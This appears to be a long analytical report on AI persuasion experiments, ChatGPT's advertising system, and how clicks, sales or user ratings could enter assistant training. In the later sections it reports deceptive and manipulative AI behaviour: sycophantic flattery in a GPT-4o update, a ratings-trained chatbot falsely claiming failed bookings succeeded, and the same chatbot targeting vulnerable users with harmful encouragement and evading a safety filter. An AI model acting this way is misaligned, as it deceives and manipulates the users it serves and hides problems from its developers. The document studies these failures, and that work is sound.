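Participants give up nothing when they change a rating on a survey, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether a conversation could change what people do with money in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a text conversation of about ten minutes. The persuader was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

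Claude raised the average gift by 17.2 pence over the control group, nearly three times the canvassers' increase of 6.4 pence. A later revision of the paper puts the increases at 21.3 and 6.6 pence. The ratio is uncertain because the June data are compatible with a canvasser effect anywhere from zero to about 13 pence. The 10.8 pence difference between the two increases is more certain, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 15.1 pence.

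A donation is a conversion in the strict sense. Unlike the conversions credited to Baidu's ads, these donations were compared with a control group, so the increase excludes money people would have given anyway. People had little at stake because they were giving away a bonus they had just received. Typing to strangers probably also suited the AI better than it suited canvassers who were used to talking to people.

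Again, the model worked from instructions and had no special training in fundraising. The researchers told it to explain concretely what a donation achieves. People rated it above the canvassers on all seven techniques in the survey, including six it wasn't told to use, so we can't tell from the ratings which technique produced the gifts.

In three further experiments on political opinions, the same team found AI more persuasive than every group of people they recruited, including elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI moved opinions by about 13 points and the debaters by 8. Much of the AI's advantage came from writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

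Ads have much less room for this. The texts in AdLlama's training data had at most 1,000 characters, or perhaps 170 words, and a headline has about a dozen words. Short text can still change minds if people read it. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points (41%) more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which implies that the message had an effect of about 7 points. But the participants had agreed to read the message, while Facebook users scroll past most ads.

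Skill at changing opinions may not carry over to changing behavior. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and actions were sometimes uncorrelated, and in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. If these effects can be unrelated, there is little reason to assume that training for a third outcome, clicks, improves both.

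### Eight weeks of quiet argument

All these participants knew they were taking part in a study, and most had a conversation on a set subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people one of two chatbots for eight weeks. One was unmodified, and the other argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without announcing that it was doing so. Some users of the unmodified chatbot then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

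Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect probably also had less time to fade.

Covert persuasion could work only when users brought up the policy, and most people have little reason to discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly that AI's success in studies has not carried over to the real world, even though every political campaign has access to the technology.

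Shopping differs from politics because people who ask an assistant what to buy raise the subject themselves. In the book experiment, people using the hidden version still chose a sponsored book twice as often as they would have by chance. The small effect on politics over eight weeks is therefore only weak evidence that an assistant with something to sell would have little effect on what people buy. Nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment with purchases over several weeks, during which users might come to trust the assistant more or learn to give its advice less weight.

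### From a click to a lasting change

Persuasion also fades. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues surveyed their participants again in September 2026, typically 5 to 10 months after the political conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They also offered people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after the charity conversations, and found that those conversations had no detectable effect on donations.

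Even the reward model for political persuasion was trained on opinions that people reported right after talking, so a change that reverted within a week counted as much as one that lasted. A click comes even earlier, often before the person has read more than a line, and is usually recorded without measuring what the person believed before or would have done without the ad.

If a bookseller trained an assistant on the choices from the book experiment, training would reward the undisguised chatbot over the one with hidden intent, and would reward conversations with more caveats about unsponsored books. It would also count readers as successes even if they later gave up their book after learning it had been promoted. To train on lasting persuasion instead, the bookseller would need a comparison group and a way to ask the same people again months later.

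Researchers now have some conversation transcripts labeled with their persuasive effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues published their measurements and 24 example conversations but withheld the remaining transcripts, partly to protect personal data and partly because someone could use them to train persuasion models.

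## ChatGPT advertising in 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. The company trains a general-purpose assistant used by more than a billion people, and it now also records which ads users click and, when advertisers report it, what they buy. In 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called ads combined with AI "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort" (Deda, 2026, *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*).

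### From impressions to purchases

The test covered logged-in adults on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI said it would match ads to the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and interactions with ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit below the answer. Advertisers paid per thousand impressions and received only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. On March 26, OpenAI reported that ads were becoming more relevant "as we learn from feedback".

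On May 5, in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), OpenAI began letting advertisers pay per click and introduced a self-service site where any approved business could set up a campaign. It had also recently launched two tools that connect an ad to what happens on the advertiser's website. One is a pixel, a piece of code on the advertiser's web pages that notifies OpenAI when a visitor buys something. The other, the Conversions API, lets the advertiser's server send the same kind of report directly. OpenAI said these signals would improve ad matching and help it build "optimization systems that are accountable to real outcomes".

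By the end of August, most campaigns used bidding based on clicks or outcomes, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In a conversion-optimized campaign, the advertiser names an event, such as a purchase, and OpenAI's system tries to show the ad where that event is likely to follow. When these campaigns use click billing, the advertiser pays for valid clicks, not conversions, according to OpenAI's advertiser guide, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*.

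OpenAI's description of how it selects ads changed along with the tools. In February, it promised to show the ad "most relevant to your chat" first. In May, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) summarized OpenAI's documentation as describing selection based primarily on relevance to the conversation. The current guide refers to "expected relevance and outcomes". An ad can now gain an advantage from what people are likely to do after seeing it, as well as from its relevance to the conversation.

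### Scale and click-through rates

On August 31, ChatGPT ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers. In October the program reached 89 countries, and OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week. Deda's company, SE Ranking, entered 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States and saw an ad on about one in four.

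Few click-through rates for ChatGPT ads are public. In June, the marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) cited an Adweek report of rates as low as 0.91%. The advertisers in Meta's AdLlama test averaged a little over 3%, but the ChatGPT figure is the bottom of a range and comes from an early stage of the program.

Ad revenue of $1 billion a year would mean roughly 550,000 to 910,000 clicks a day if it all came from clicks priced at $3 to $5, the starting maximum bid OpenAI recommends. The true number would be higher if advertisers paid less than their maximum bid, as they often do, and lower if some ads were billed by impression. At the estimated rate, OpenAI would need at most about two weeks to collect as many clicks as the Upworthy archive contains.

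A single advertiser learns much more slowly. Suppose the bookstore compares two texts with CTRs near 0.91% and a relative difference of 10%. Each text needs about 174,000 impressions by the rule of thumb for A/B tests. That would mean about 1,600 clicks per text, which would cost about $6,300 at $4 a click. The store also can't see which conversations its ad appeared in. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that the ads match queries that OpenAI's system writes and advertisers cannot view. Only OpenAI can combine the conversation, the ad and the result across thousands of businesses.

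The published sales results don't show how many purchases the ads caused. OpenAI mentions an online retailer that earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days. *OpenAI gains 20 measurement partners for ChatGPT Ads* (Rijo, 2026) reports a measurement company's finding that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per new customer through ChatGPT than through search ads. Neither figure comes from a lift test. If attribution inflated the retailer's figure by a factor of three to four, as it did TikTok's count of new users, the ads caused about $0.75 to $1.00 in sales for each dollar spent.

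### How the system picks an ad

In October OpenAI described the software behind the ads. This account follows EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), with a bookstore added as an example. Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that their book club wants something short to read on a weekend away.

1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries, perhaps "short novels for book clubs", and into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts about similar things have similar lists.
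2. The system searches an index for ads whose embeddings are close to those of the conversation. It uses an approximate method, which saves time by not comparing the conversation with every ad and may occasionally miss a good match.
3. A language model interprets the chat and nominates candidates. It might notice from an earlier message that the group has already read the novel in one of the ads.
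4. Each candidate goes through checks for eligibility, relevance and engagement. Other filters apply the advertiser's targeting and OpenAI's policies, control how fast a campaign spends its budget, and remove duplicates.
5. An auction tool determines which ad wins and what the advertiser pays. The language model does not set the price.
6. A final check can remove an ad that is inappropriate or arrives too late. A different language model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below ChatGPT's reply.

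Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, calls the model in the middle of this process an orchestrator, meaning it coordinates the other programs. It infers what the user wants from several messages, whereas a conventional search ad responds to a single query.

OpenAI calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". In the usual version of such an auction, each ad's score is its bid $b$ multiplied by a weight $q$ for relevance, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up:

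$$\text{score} = b\,q, \qquad \text{price} = \frac{b_2\,q_2}{q_1}$$

where 1 is the winner and 2 the runner-up. Suppose the bookstore bids $4 a click with a weight of 0.9 and a large retailer bids $5 with a weight of 0.6. The bookstore wins by 3.6 to 3.0 and pays $3.33. If its weight rose to 1, it would pay $3.00. OpenAI has not published its exact formula, but if past clicks affect the weight, an advertiser can get cheaper clicks by writing text that more people click on.

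The ad services, models and code are separate from those that write ChatGPT's answers, so a fault in the ad system doesn't hold up the reply. Within this arrangement, records of clicks and sales could have an effect in four places:

| Place | Who or what produces the text | Training on clicks or sales |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of ad | Advertisers | Very likely, but perhaps not of a language model |
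| Ad text | Advertisers, with optional AI tools | None known |
| Sponsored Agent | A chatbot working for a business | None known |
| Ordinary answers | ChatGPT | None known |

### Choosing the ad

OpenAI says it uses people's responses to choose ads. To select ads by expected outcome, the system has to predict who will click or buy, and the practical way to do this is to train a model on past clicks and purchases. The engagement check probably works similarly, though OpenAI could also base it on how often people hide an ad.

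It is less clear what the nominating language model learned from. EconoTimes describes it as "post-trained", meaning it had further training after learning from general text. That training could have used clicks or people's judgments about whether an ad suited a conversation. A small statistical model might make all the predictions about clicks and sales, while the language model only judges what the chat is about.

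A model that learns to choose ads can increase clicks by showing each ad to people who are already likely to click it, without making the text more persuasive. Suppose 3% of people who ask about novels click a bookstore's ad, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. If half of the impressions go to each group, the click-through rate is 1.75%. If the system learns to show the ad only to people who ask about novels, the rate rises to 3%, although the wording is the same and no individual is more likely to click than before.

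If an advertiser supplies several texts for one product, the model that selects ads also selects the wording. It can then favor whichever text gets the most clicks, as Kuaishou's reward model did with drafts of its notifications. Advertisers have good reason to supply several texts. Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* identified the ad itself as the main thing advertisers could change to improve their results, when the only format was text with a small logo.

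The selection system also shows users irrelevant ads. In SE Ranking's data, 14.35% of the ads were off topic, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026). A shortage of suitable advertisers could explain many of these, so they are not evidence that OpenAI puts clicks ahead of relevance. OpenAI does not accept political ads and keeps ads away from conversations about politics and personal health, so anything its models learn from ad clicks would come mostly from shopping and similar decisions.

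### Writing the ad

On September 16, in *Reimagining advertising with AI*, OpenAI announced AI creative tools for its advertising site and a way to make an ad by writing a few prompts in ChatGPT Work. In June, before such tools were available, Digital Applied had found them described in OpenAI's terms. The terms covered features that generate, modify, optimize, localize or translate an ad, using material such as the advertiser's catalog, website and images.

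"Optimize" here could mean that a model shortens a line to fit the format, follows general advice about good ads, reads a list of the store's most successful texts, or learns from clicks through reinforcement learning, as AdLlama did. Only the last trains a language model to write text that gets clicks. OpenAI is not known to have done this, though it has the click records and expertise to do so.

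OpenAI could also get some of the same benefit without training a model to write ads. If the creative tools produce ten versions of the bookstore's ad and the selection system shows the one with the highest predicted response, people will see text that is more likely to be clicked than the average draft. The gain would depend on how accurately OpenAI predicts responses. In a similar system at Meta, the ranking model was poor at identifying the best text.

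OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* make advertisers responsible for the "accuracy, completeness, currency, and substantiation" of generated text, including claims about prices and expected results. This applies to text they "approve or use, or that are applied to your Campaign". The last phrase suggests that some text may run without the advertiser approving each version. If OpenAI's tools can skip the approval that Meta required for every AdLlama rewrite, users could see an invented discount before the advertiser has read it.

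OpenAI's model writes the introduction to each ad without the advertiser's involvement, and OpenAI calls this text neutral. If OpenAI trained the model on clicks, the introductions would probably become less neutral over time, because a warmer introduction is likely to get more clicks. Outsiders could check for this fairly easily by collecting introductions over several months and comparing their wording.

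### Talking with a Sponsored Agent

OpenAI also began testing Sponsored Agents on September 16. Clicking an ad can open a chatbot sponsored by the advertiser instead of the advertiser's web page. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* described an early version that could answer questions, show products and collect contact details from potential customers.

The bookstore's Sponsored Agent could ask a customer what their book club enjoyed last month, as a salesperson might. It would also have much more opportunity to persuade than an ad does. The book-choice experiment suggests that a Sponsored Agent could influence what people buy with instructions alone, without training on sales. Its effect depends first on what the business may tell it to do and whether it can discuss competitors' products.

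The conversations could also become unusually good training data. A click on an ad labels one or two lines of text, whereas a purchase after a conversation with an agent labels the whole conversation, including the customer's questions and objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained their reward model for political persuasion on about 56,000 conversations. If one click in a hundred led to a conversation, ChatGPT's ads would produce that many conversations in six to ten days, at the rate estimated above. The labels would be worse than the study's, since a purchase doesn't show the agent changed the person's mind, and most conversations would end without a purchase.

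No model is known to have learned from the results of these conversations. OpenAI says on its user help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, that a person who messages an advertiser through an ad shares only the messages sent directly to that advertiser, not their other chats. This statement does not cover what OpenAI may do with the messages.

Answer independence may not cover these agents either. The principle concerns ChatGPT's answers, and a business sponsors an agent so that it will talk about the business. People who know this can discount what the agent says, as they would with a shop assistant. But the agent opens inside ChatGPT, where people are used to advice that nobody has paid for, and many participants in the book experiment failed to notice bias even when the products were labeled "Sponsored".

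### ChatGPT's ordinary answers

OpenAI's strongest commitment is about ordinary answers. When it launched ads, it said that they "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that it optimizes answers for what is most helpful. According to its help page, advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" a response, the chat model has no access to the ads by default, and hiding or clicking an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory of the user. But if a user chooses to show ChatGPT an ad and ask about it, that conversation may inform later chats.

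For users who allow personalization, the ad system may draw on the current conversation, including ChatGPT's answers. If ChatGPT suggests three short novels, that can help a bookstore's ad appear. OpenAI could therefore, in principle, work out which kinds of answers tend to come before a purchase. A model trained to produce more of those answers would steer people toward shopping even if no advertiser had paid for a mention. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, and doing so would conflict with its stated principles.

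The separation described in October does not rule out training on ad clicks, because it concerns how the software runs. A company could train its answering model on last month's ad clicks and then run the ads and the answers on separate computers. OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers would, on a natural reading, exclude such training. The same is true of the statement by OpenAI's Asad Awan, in Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026), that ads "do not influence the core organic model". This is the closest OpenAI has come to a statement about the model itself, but Awan did not mention training data.

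### What OpenAI may do with the data

The help page lists "how you interact with ads" among the signals that OpenAI may use to personalize ads. It does not address whether OpenAI may train a language model on those interactions. Users can delete their ad data, after which OpenAI stops using it to show them ads and removes it from its servers within 30 days. Deleting the data would not by itself undo any training already done on it.

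Pixel data falls under OpenAI's *Conversion Terms*, which define it broadly to include identifiers such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers, as well as "transactions and actions that individuals take" on the advertiser's site or elsewhere. This definition covers what OpenAI can receive about a purchase, but doesn't by itself grant a right to train models. Advertisers who supply material to the creative tools must have the permissions OpenAI needs to "use the Ad Materials as described in these Ad Tools Terms". The uses this covers also depend on the purposes listed elsewhere in the terms.

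In its public explanations, OpenAI mentions using clicks and conversions only to measure and improve advertising. It promises answer independence, but the current wording covers only the result, so users have to infer what the promise means for training. An explicit commitment never to train the answering model on ad clicks, conversions or Sponsored Agent chats would remove most of the ambiguity.

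### Can outsiders check?

Critics object that users cannot verify the promise. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites an argument from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge that labeling the ads does little for ordinary people, because without access to the training data or the fine-tuning process they cannot tell whether OpenAI has adjusted the answers to favor a product. The center also doubts that a labeled box will satisfy advertisers for long. It quotes Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, who wrote in January that conversational interfaces let people "go beyond static messages and links". Sponsored Agents fit that description, although they start after a click and do not appear in ordinary answers.

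OpenAI responds to such doubts by pointing to the separate systems, the labels and its own monitoring. In March it reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said few people dismissed the ads. In August it said its measures of trust and relevance had remained strong. These are reasonable things to monitor, but trust is a poor test of whether the answers are independent of advertising. The book experiment showed that a chatbot can sway people's choices while few of them notice any bias.

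Critics have offered only weak evidence that advertising altered ChatGPT's answers. Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT changed their algorithm 46 days before announcing ads* analyzed 206,412 ChatGPT responses across 43 brands and found that brand visibility and citation patterns began to shift on December 1, 2025. The marketing agency links this shift to OpenAI's announcement of ads on January 16. But the first ads appeared 70 days after the shift began, and OpenAI changes its models and search features for many reasons. A before-and-after comparison can't separate those reasons from advertising.

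More relevantly, SE Ranking found that ChatGPT cited the advertiser as a source in only 3.63% of the cases where an ad appeared. This is evidence against crude favoritism toward advertisers. But the figure needs a baseline, because a suitable advertiser is also more likely to be a suitable source. The 3.63% would be suspicious if ChatGPT cited the same companies in 1% of comparable answers without ads, but reassuring if it cited them in 5%.

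The largest academic audit examined who sees the ads. Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa ran 91 simulated accounts through more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, as Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports. Accounts that appeared to belong to lower-income people were more likely to receive ads, regardless of race. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) also discusses who sees the ads. No known published audit has compared ChatGPT's answers with and without ads.

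Such an audit would be feasible. OpenAI lets people on the Free plan turn off ads in exchange for lower usage limits, so researchers could create similar accounts, turn off ads in a random half of them and ask both halves the same questions. Suppose advertisers' products normally appear in 5% of answers. To detect an increase to 6%, the rule of thumb requires about

$$n \approx \frac{16 \times 0.055 \times 0.945}{0.01^2} \approx 8{,}300$$

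answers in each group. The true number would be higher, because answers to the same question resemble one another, but the academic audit was already several times that size.

This comparison would show whether showing ads changes an answer at the time, but not whether OpenAI had trained the answering model on ad results. The same model presumably serves both groups, so any learned preference would appear equally in both. To test for that, auditors would need OpenAI to let them inspect the training data or compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without ad results.

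## Routes from user response to the training of general-purpose assistants

OpenAI was training ChatGPT on users' reactions before it sold ads. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. This is the best-documented case of user response changing a general-purpose assistant.

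### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains updates to its models. The model first imitates good responses, then goes through reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on user ratings. The resulting model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

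OpenAI believes that the changes in the update, taken together, weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It has not published the formula, but a weighted sum shows how this can happen:

$$R = w_1\, r_{\text{primary}} + w_2\, r_{\text{ratings}}$$

Suppose a user plans to spend all their savings on opening a bookstore. A candid answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the primary signal, and the flattering answer scores 1.5 points higher on predicted ratings. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and predicted ratings have a weight of 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.5 points. If both weights are 0.5, the flattering answer leads by 0.25 points, and training makes flattery more likely.

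Ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called ratings a likely contributor but did not publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without them, so how much they contributed is unknown.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account of the same events.

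### Why the tests missed it

None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do, and the results of the general behavior tests looked good. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it based on that result.

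The A/B test measured ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage patterns, so a model that won approval through flattery would do well on the test as well as on the training reward. Meta had a similar problem with AdLlama, whose second reward model could not detect errors it shared with the first.

Afterward OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would block a launch over problems with deception, personality or other behavior, even if the A/B results were good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to let volunteers try some updates early. OpenAI did not promise to stop training on ratings, but it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That could penalize flattery that people come to regret, though it would do less to protect people who stay happy with a flattering assistant for years.

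### How a rating differs from a click or a sale

Unlike a click on a headline, a rating comes after the user has read the text, so users can penalize an answer that turns out worse than it first appeared. A rating is also free, unlike a purchase, and most people can skip it, so ratings come only from users who choose to give them.

Ratings also seldom come in matched pairs. A user usually rates one answer to one question, so a low score may reflect a difficult question more than a bad answer, much as a low click-through rate may reflect a dull product.

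The largest difference between ad tests and user ratings is in how they reward persuasion. A well-designed ad test rewards text that gets people to do something they would not otherwise have done. A user, however, may give a thumbs-up because the answer agreed with what they already believed. Training on ratings can produce an assistant that changes fewer minds, because agreeing with users is an easier way to get their approval. But if changing what a user does leads to better ratings later, training will reward that too.

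### Targeting the users most open to manipulation

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had simulated this kind of training the year before, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open Meta chatbot with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In each round, the chatbot talked with the simulated users, and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. This algorithm learns from ratings of single answers, so it does not need pairs of answers to compare.

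The chatbot learned harmful behavior in all four settings:

- With users tempted by drugs, violence or theft, it learned to encourage them if they wanted encouragement.
- When a booking tool failed, it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, since users gave bad ratings to error messages and could not see the tool.
- With users unsure whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks, because those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings later in the conversation.
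- When users asked about politics, it learned to agree with even extreme views.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such behavior, which is unrealistic for the first setting. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in that setting with only 2% of users open to manipulation. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

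Simple arithmetic explains why such a small minority is enough. Let $v$ be the share of vulnerable users, $g$ the reward gained by giving one of them a harmful answer, and $\ell$ the reward lost by giving that answer to anyone else. The average change in reward is

$$\text{harmful answers for everyone: } vg-(1-v)\ell, \qquad \text{for vulnerable users only: } vg$$

If $v$ is 2%, giving harmful answers to everyone increases the average reward only if $g$ is more than 49 times $\ell$. Giving them only to vulnerable users always increases it, if the model can identify those users. In the main experiment, the descriptions of vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held when Williams and colleagues removed that clue but left others.

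AdLlama could not have learned to tailor its text to individual readers, because it received the advertiser's text but no information about who would read the ad. An assistant often has a good deal of information about its user, especially if it has memory of earlier chats. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Safeguards that moved the problem

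Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up as much as 75% of the data, harmful behavior fell only a little. But the trained models did better on standard safety tests, which could mislead a developer into thinking the problem was solved.

They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The filter missed this, and users might miss it too.

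Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training on ratings. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored the same on them as the original model. A general test is unlikely to include the particular clues that trigger such behavior. A developer would have to inspect conversations like those used in training to find the behavior, and outsiders usually cannot see these conversations.

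Training on ratings also made Google's Gemma 2 models more harmful, including the larger version with 27 billion parameters. But none of the experiments involved real users, and Williams and colleagues concede that the reward for encouraging risky actions was unrealistic. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o showed a milder form of the problem in a real product, though OpenAI did not report whether the model had singled out vulnerable users.

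### Four routes into an assistant

Click-trained systems could affect a general-purpose assistant through their parameters, their data, their training method, or feedback from users they share with the assistant. The evidence for these routes differs greatly.

| Route | What would happen | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | A developer builds an ad model's parameters into an assistant | None known |
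| Data | An assistant trains on records of clicks or sales | Limited |
| Method | A developer trains a chatbot the same way on another measure | Strong |
| Shared feedback | Reactions to one product shape both its answers and its ads | Strong for ratings, none known for ad results |

In the known cases, developers have built ad models from general-purpose models. AdLlama was built from Llama 2, and the newer Alibaba and Baidu systems from Qwen. No developer is known to have used the weights of a click-trained model in an assistant, and there is little reason to, since these models are small and specialized. A developer could still train an assistant on text written by an ad model. Published ads may also enter later training data when companies collect text from the web, but they would be a tiny part of it, and the assistant would learn to predict the ads without being rewarded for clicks.

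General-purpose models may have been trained on the public Upworthy archive and learned from it which headlines won. This differs from rewarding a model for writing winning headlines, though a developer could use the archive for either.

Microsoft has made the most direct statement about training on ad data. In August 2024 it said it would use consumer data from Bing, its MSN news site and its Copilot assistant, including people's interactions with ads, to help train Copilot's models. It did not explain what the models would learn from those interactions. They might learn which products people look for or which wording gets a click, and only the second would resemble AdLlama's training. The statement shows that a major company intended to use ad interactions to train an assistant, but it is not evidence of any effect on Copilot's answers.

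Meta adapted AdLlama's training from the usual method for chatbots, so applying it to chatbots requires little more than a new measure of success. Williams and colleagues cite work at Chai, a maker of companion chatbots. In 2023, Chai's researchers trained a reward model on signs of user engagement, then used it to reject low-scoring replies before users saw them. Average conversation length rose by up to 70%.

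Meta researchers went further in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), training a reward model to predict whether a chatbot's answer would get a "Love" reaction. They used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and "Love" reactions rose by 28% in a live test. They also ran into reward hacking and had to balance the rewards carefully. Both projects show that developers can train a chatbot on what its users do, though neither company used ad clicks.

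OpenAI says that user ratings of ChatGPT's answers have influenced its training. Ads now appear below some answers and could affect how people rate them or how often they return. OpenAI also considers usage patterns when deciding whether to launch an update. If a company also considered ad revenue, sales could influence which version it releases without any clicks entering the training data. This influence would be weak compared with direct training, because OpenAI released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, whereas a single round of reinforcement learning can adjust a model hundreds of times.

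### What other companies say about ads and training

When a company uses chats to choose ads, information passes from the assistant to the ad system. Training an assistant on ad results would send information the other way, and a policy that permits the first does not necessarily permit the second. The table summarizes public statements by the companies or their executives, with dates because companies often revise these policies.

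| Company | Ads and the assistant | Training on interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Uses chats with Meta AI to personalize ads on its apps (from December 2025) | Interactions with its AI features |
| Google | Ads in AI search results, no plans for ads in the Gemini app (January 2026) | Gemini chats, unless the user turns this off |
| Microsoft | Ads in Copilot | Copilot chats and ad interactions, with an opt-out (August 2024) |
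| Amazon | Ads in Rufus, a shopping assistant | Customers' ratings of Rufus's answers (2024) |
| xAI | Planned to let advertisers pay to appear in Grok's suggestions (August 2025) | Grok chats and posts on X, with an opt-out |
| Anthropic | Promised to keep Claude free of ads (February 2026) | Chats, if the user allows it (August 2025) |

Meta's policy is the clearest example of a company using chats to choose ads. If someone talks to Meta AI about hiking, Meta may show them ads for boots on Facebook or Instagram. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics this way, and the policy excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea at launch. Meta also trains AI models on conversations with Meta AI. Neither practice means that Meta rewards the assistant during training when a user buys an advertised product.

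Among these statements, only Microsoft's mentions ad interactions as training data for an assistant. Amazon's Rufus is an assistant for shoppers, and its developers have described using reinforcement learning on customers' ratings. A shopper's rating of a recommendation probably reflects how much they like the product as well as how honest the advice was.

Claude has no ads, which removes the most obvious source of data on ad performance, but Anthropic can still learn from conversations and ratings. The GPT-4o update showed that an assistant can become sycophantic without advertising. A promise about ads therefore doesn't determine how a company uses approval or engagement in training, and neither does OpenAI's principle of answer independence.

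### Habits that spread along with the reward

If a company did reward an assistant for sales, the effects might extend beyond shopping. Training can strengthen habits that the reward never mentions, as long as they tend to occur in high-scoring text. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that can be read from the text itself, it reduces to

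$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly a text shows the trait, $T$ is the average of $s$ over everything the model writes, and $\omega$ is a text's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Suppose 20% of a model's ads for a bookstore sound urgent, and a training step makes those ads 1.3 times as likely. The share of urgent ads rises to 26%, and the covariance is 0.06. The increase is the same whether urgency caused the extra clicks or just appeared in ads that offered a better discount.

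Soubki and colleagues tested this on a half-billion-parameter model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, not on whether it pleased the user. In training runs where the hints were right at least half the time, the model became deferential and followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. A model that cannot do the arithmetic and guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so following such hints at least doubles its reward.

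The equation measures how far a habit has spread but does not predict how far it will spread. A researcher who wanted to know whether training on ads makes an assistant's medical advice more urgent would have to measure $\omega$ on medical questions as well. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behavior learned in one of their settings often appeared in others, which is some evidence that habits carry over. In the courtroom experiment by Wei, Desai and colleagues, models trained to win convictions also invented more claims when selling a house. All these models learned from simulated people rather than from ad clicks.

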